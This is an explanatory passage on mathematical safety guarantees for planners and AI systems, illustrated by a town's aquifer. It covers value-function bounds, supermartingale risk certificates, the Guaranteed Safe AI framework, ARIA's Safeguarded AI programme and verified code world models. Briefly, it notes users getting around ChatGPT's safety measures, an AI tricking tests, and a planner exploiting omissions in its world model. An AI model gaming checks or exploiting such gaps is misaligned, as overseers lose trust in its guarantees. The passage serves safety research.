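If the residual is at most 0.01 in every state, the value function is off by at most 1 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and by at most 10 at γ = 0.999. The error can equal this bound. The pipeline delivers 2 units of water a year, which is worth 40 in total at γ = 0.95. If the value function estimates 39 in every year, the residual is 0.05, because 2 + 0.95 × 39 = 39.05. The bound is then 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which is exactly the error.

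The same bound holds for the best policy's equation, which takes a maximum over actions. A planner that always takes the action with the highest E[r + γV(s′)] can fall short of the best policy's value by up to 2δ/(1 − γ), since V may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the planner follows. At γ = 0.999, a residual of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 20. If the planner computes the expectation with an inaccurate world model, the error from the simulation lemma adds to this loss.

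A tester can rarely determine the residual from records alone. Suppose wells never stop pumping and there is no discounting. Their value is 10 before anyone knows the type of rock, and afterwards it is 100 with probability 0.7 or −200 with probability 0.3. A single town's record therefore differs from the equation by 90 or by 210, even though the value function is exactly right and the differences average out: 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 210 = 0. To distinguish chance from an error in the estimate, a tester needs a model or many records from the same state. The bound also requires a small residual in *every* state, and a tester can't measure the residual for an aquifer full of brine if no record contains one.

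Even a residual of zero everywhere leaves the rewards themselves unchecked.

### A certificate for the risk of disaster

Sometimes the town needs only a limit on the probability of one terrible outcome, such as the aquifer running dry. Suppose someone can give every state a score B that meets four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is 1 in the starting state.
- From any state outside the disaster, the expected score next year is no higher than the score this year.
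- B is at least 100 in every disaster state.

The chance of ever reaching disaster is then at most 1 per cent. To prove this, we freeze the score when disaster first occurs. The frozen score still never rises in expectation, so its expected value after t years is at most 1. Let q be the probability that disaster has occurred by then. The frozen score is at least 100 in those futures and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least 100q. Therefore 100q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 0.01. This is true for every t, so the limit applies over any length of time and needs no discount factor. Mathematicians call a score like this a non-negative *supermartingale*.

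For example, a town pumps water from an aquifer while its level is normal, stops pumping when the level is low, and is building a second source of water. Once that source is ready, the town closes the wells and the aquifer is secure.

| State this year | Probabilities for next year | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (the start) | Normal 0.90, low 0.02, secure 0.08 | 1 |
| Low | Normal 0.96, dry 0.04 | 5 |
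| Dry (the disaster) | | 100 |
| Secure | Secure 1 | 0 |

Only two sums need checking:

from normal: 0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.08 × 0 = 1.00, which is no more than 1

from low: 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.96, which is less than 5

So the aquifer runs dry with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Solving the chain exactly gives 0.99 per cent.

The certificate applies to only one policy. If the town kept pumping at a low level and the chance of running dry from there were 0.5, the second sum would be 50.5 and these scores would prove nothing. The proof therefore depends on a forecast of what people will do in year twenty, as the wells' expected value did.

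### Learning a certificate for a neural policy

When a neural network runs the pumps and the water level varies continuously, nobody can write the scores by hand, so researchers train a second network to output B. They sample states and penalise the network wherever it breaks one of the four conditions. Because samples can't prove that the conditions hold everywhere, a separate program then divides the whole range of states into small boxes. For each box, it calculates the lowest score B could have this year and the highest expected score that could follow next year. If the conditions hold for these worst-case figures in every box, they hold for every state in the range. If a box fails, the program splits it into smaller ones or returns a counterexample for further training.

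With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the network that proposed the certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a UK research programme she directs, Ammann describes the same division of labour. AI searches for a result, and a small, trusted checker confirms it, which takes much less work than finding it.

The number of boxes limits the method. With 100 intervals for each variable, a model with three variables needs a million boxes and one with ten variables needs 10²⁰. A model that divides the aquifer into ten thousand cells has far too many boxes to check, unless someone can prove properties of its parts separately and combine the results.

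Ammann's thesis gives some idea of where the field stood in 2026. It suggests that direct methods may not be able to prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and that learned certificates are a promising alternative. It also describes progress from toy examples towards verified components and whole systems. Certifying a neural controller for a regional water supply would go well beyond those toy examples.

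Another approach is to learn a simpler model that is easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it, a smaller model that supports formal reasoning. It cites earlier research in which the abstraction's error can be measured. A proof about the smaller model can then account for that error.

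### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designing whole AI systems around such proofs. Their framework has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, the *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

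They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Tests are weakest over long horizons because conditions change after the test, and a powerful AI system will itself cause some of that change. For example, an autonomous car might drive safely for a million miles until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

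Each component can be more or less ambitious:

| Component | Modest version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | One model of how the world changes | A set or distribution of models that covers every relevant future effect and errs towards caution |
| Safety specification | A definition of harm for one setting, such as a maximum salt content | A general ban on causing harm, with formal definitions of harm and causation |
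| Verifier | An estimated limit on the probability of harm, which converges as computation increases | A proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs |

A proven limit on a probability, such as the 1 per cent above, falls between the two versions of the verifier. The specification can also be a set or distribution of rules, when nobody is sure which one is right.

Using a set of models would help the town if its geologists could not defend the figure of 0.7 for a robust aquifer. The scores would have to meet the four conditions under both the robust model and the fragile one, and the limit would then hold whichever is true. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this caution has a drawback, since one very pessimistic model in the set may leave the town with no plan it can certify.

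### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Its plans have changed considerably. According to Ammann, the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

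David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the skills the work was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Ammann later succeeded him. In her thesis, she moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

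The change matters for long-run planning because the programme has also moved away from physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned second funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes will not go ahead. Existing projects of that kind, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end, but new demonstrations focus on cybersecurity. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed rolling funding for cybersecurity and active research on supermartingale certificates and on certifying AI agents.

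Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People can write down a firewall's rules exactly, and attackers will soon reveal a mistake. Ammann also lists water and wastewater operations as possible applications, but an aquifer has neither of these advantages, so success with firewalls would be only weak evidence about groundwater forecasts.

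### World models written as programs

Proofs are easier when the world model is a readable program instead of a neural network. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the rules of a small world and writes a program that computes the next state. The system accepts the program only if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A second model may also review the program.

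An accepted program can't accumulate errors over a rollout the way a step-by-step predictor does. In three small worlds, the programs exactly reproduced all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps each, while a language model that predicted one state at a time reproduced none.

Schwoebel and colleagues then tested whether this accuracy improves decisions. In a simulated software project, a planner chose actions for 12 steps. Its score was the work it shipped minus the bugs and half the technical debt.

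| How the planner chose actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the accepted program | 7.5 |
| Looking three steps ahead with the real rules | 7.5 |
| Following a simple rule, with no lookahead | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model as simulator | 0.0 |

The planner that used the language model did worse than chance, but inaccurate predictions may not be the only reason. Whenever the model's reply could not be parsed as a state, the experiment treated the action as having no effect, so the zero result reflects both false predictions and unreadable replies. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this and say their conclusion doesn't depend on the split. The result shows that using this simulator was worse than using none, but not how much of the harm came from false predictions. The planner also looked only two steps ahead with the language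 model because it took 86 seconds per episode, compared with 0.03 for the program.

#### Replaying the past

The planner's program came from written rules, which the town doesn't have for its aquifer. The town does have records, and it could accept only programs that reproduce what happened when past actions are replayed in them. Schwoebel and colleagues tried this in the same simulated project. A language model wrote programs from up to 1,000 recorded steps, without the rules, and the researchers checked them against the truth on test states chosen to exercise every rule. These programs were right 43 per cent of the time, while programs written from the rules were always right. A small neural network trained on the same records did about as well, at 40 per cent. On states ten times larger than those in the records, the programs still scored 43 per cent, but the network scored zero.

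A larger language model did not help. It reproduced about 90 per cent of the recorded steps but was right on only 33 per cent of the test states. The records came from random play, which seldom built up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. In another experiment, an agent chose its actions to rule out as many of 108 candidate rules as possible. It identified all five hidden rules, after about 11 steps on average, whereas random play never identified two of them. The town's records have the same gap if no town has pumped its aquifer hard. Filling that gap by experiment would mean pumping an aquifer hard enough to find out whether it fails.

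The programs also have to stay small. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the code from stated rules, accuracy was 100 per cent for four interacting rules, 53 per cent for eight and 15 per cent for sixteen. The acceptance checks don't reliably catch such mistakes. In another test, where a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the code, every program passed the checks but none was fully correct.

#### An ablation on ARC-AGI-3

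ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. Scores are higher when the player finishes levels in few actions compared with people. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) measured what each of these components contributes by giving the same coding agent four sets of instructions. The first required a written description of the game's rules. The second also required a program that simulates the game, and the third added regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth added a fixed format and tools that replay every recorded action and compare the predicted screens with the real ones.

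| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full version with replay scored highest every time, but it beat simplification alone by only 0.6 to 8.6 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the agent with only a description. Requiring a program without replay lowered the score in three of the four settings. A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of these instructions. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a description finished every level and used 41 per cent fewer actions than people. It scored 96.0,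 compared with 98.8 for the version with replay.

Replay therefore seems to help, but Rodionov can't attribute the whole gain to it, because the last version also supplied templates and a fixed format. Each agent played each of the 25 public games only once. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games, so they may have been trained on them. The agents with only a description could still write short programs. A false rule also soon causes a wrong prediction in these games, whereas an aquifer model with a false rule can pass every replay for decades before the rule matters.

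### When the model or the specification is wrong

All of these guarantees are relative to a model. If the town's model leaves out seawater, a certificate gives no protection against it, and a planner that searches for certified plans may pick one that exploits the omission. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case, but the proof covers only the cases in the model.

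Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all relevant effects and overestimate them where possible. Ammann adds a program that compares new observations with the model during use and reports anything unexpected. She also describes controllers with a certified backup. These measures help if a hazard gives some warning, such as rising salt in a test well. Otherwise the town has to rely on someone thinking of the hazard in advance. A proof makes that easier than a neural network's score alone, because the proof's assumptions are written down, and a hydrologist who reads them may notice that they leave out the sea.

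Another objection is that tiny errors in single steps add up over a long horizon. Suppose a normal aquifer in the chain above also has an unmodelled chance of 0.001 a year of suddenly running dry. The true lifetime risk is then about 2.2 per cent, more than twice the certified limit. In general, if the expected score can rise by up to e each year, the proof gives only

probability of disaster within t years ≤ (1 + et)/100

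If the model omits a 0.001 chance each year of reaching a state with a score of 100, the expected score can rise by about 0.1 a year more than the model predicts. The limit on the risk is then 5 per cent after forty years. After 990 years it reaches 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out.

The town can allow for errors in its model by certifying a looser limit on its risk. With scores of 1 for normal, 3 for low, 50 for dry and 0 for secure, the certified limit is 2 per cent, and the expected score falls by 0.04 a year from both the normal and the low state. The limit therefore still holds if the model has missed a chance of disaster of up to about 0.0008 a year in each of those states. This margin exists because the town eventually closes its wells. If it pumped forever, the expected score could not keep falling by a fixed amount each year without going below zero, so a plan that ends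 the exposure is easier to certify than one that manages it forever.

Someone still has to show that the unmodelled chance is that small. If disasters are independent, being 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below 0.0008 takes about 3,700 years of disaster-free records, added up over many similar aquifers. For very rare hazards, the records will be too short, so the evidence has to come from geology.

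Human preferences are harder to express in a proof than water levels are. "The aquifer is dry" is a condition on a few variables, but "the wetland is healthy" raises the translation problem, since the model may have no variable that matches what residents mean by "healthy." A specification doesn't have to include everything people want, however. It can rule out a few disasters and leave the evaluator to rank the remaining plans. This works for disasters that people can name and measure, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other loss.

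Setting even a simple limit requires a value judgment. If doing nothing carries a 5 per cent risk of leaving the town without water, a fixed limit of 1 per cent would rule out a plan that lowers the risk to 2 per cent. Ammann mentions specifications that compare a plan's risk with the risk of doing nothing, and these would allow that plan. She also wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, with formal bargaining methods to combine their views. She lists this among the programme's open problems.

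A distribution over specifications, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for uncertain cases, can hide a disagreement without settling it. Suppose the town learns the distribution from a survey that hardly mentioned the wetland, and the specifications that protect it get a probability of only 0.5 per cent. A plan that is certain to drain the wetland but meets all the other specifications then has a calculated probability of 0.5 per cent of violating the right one, which is within a 1 per cent limit.
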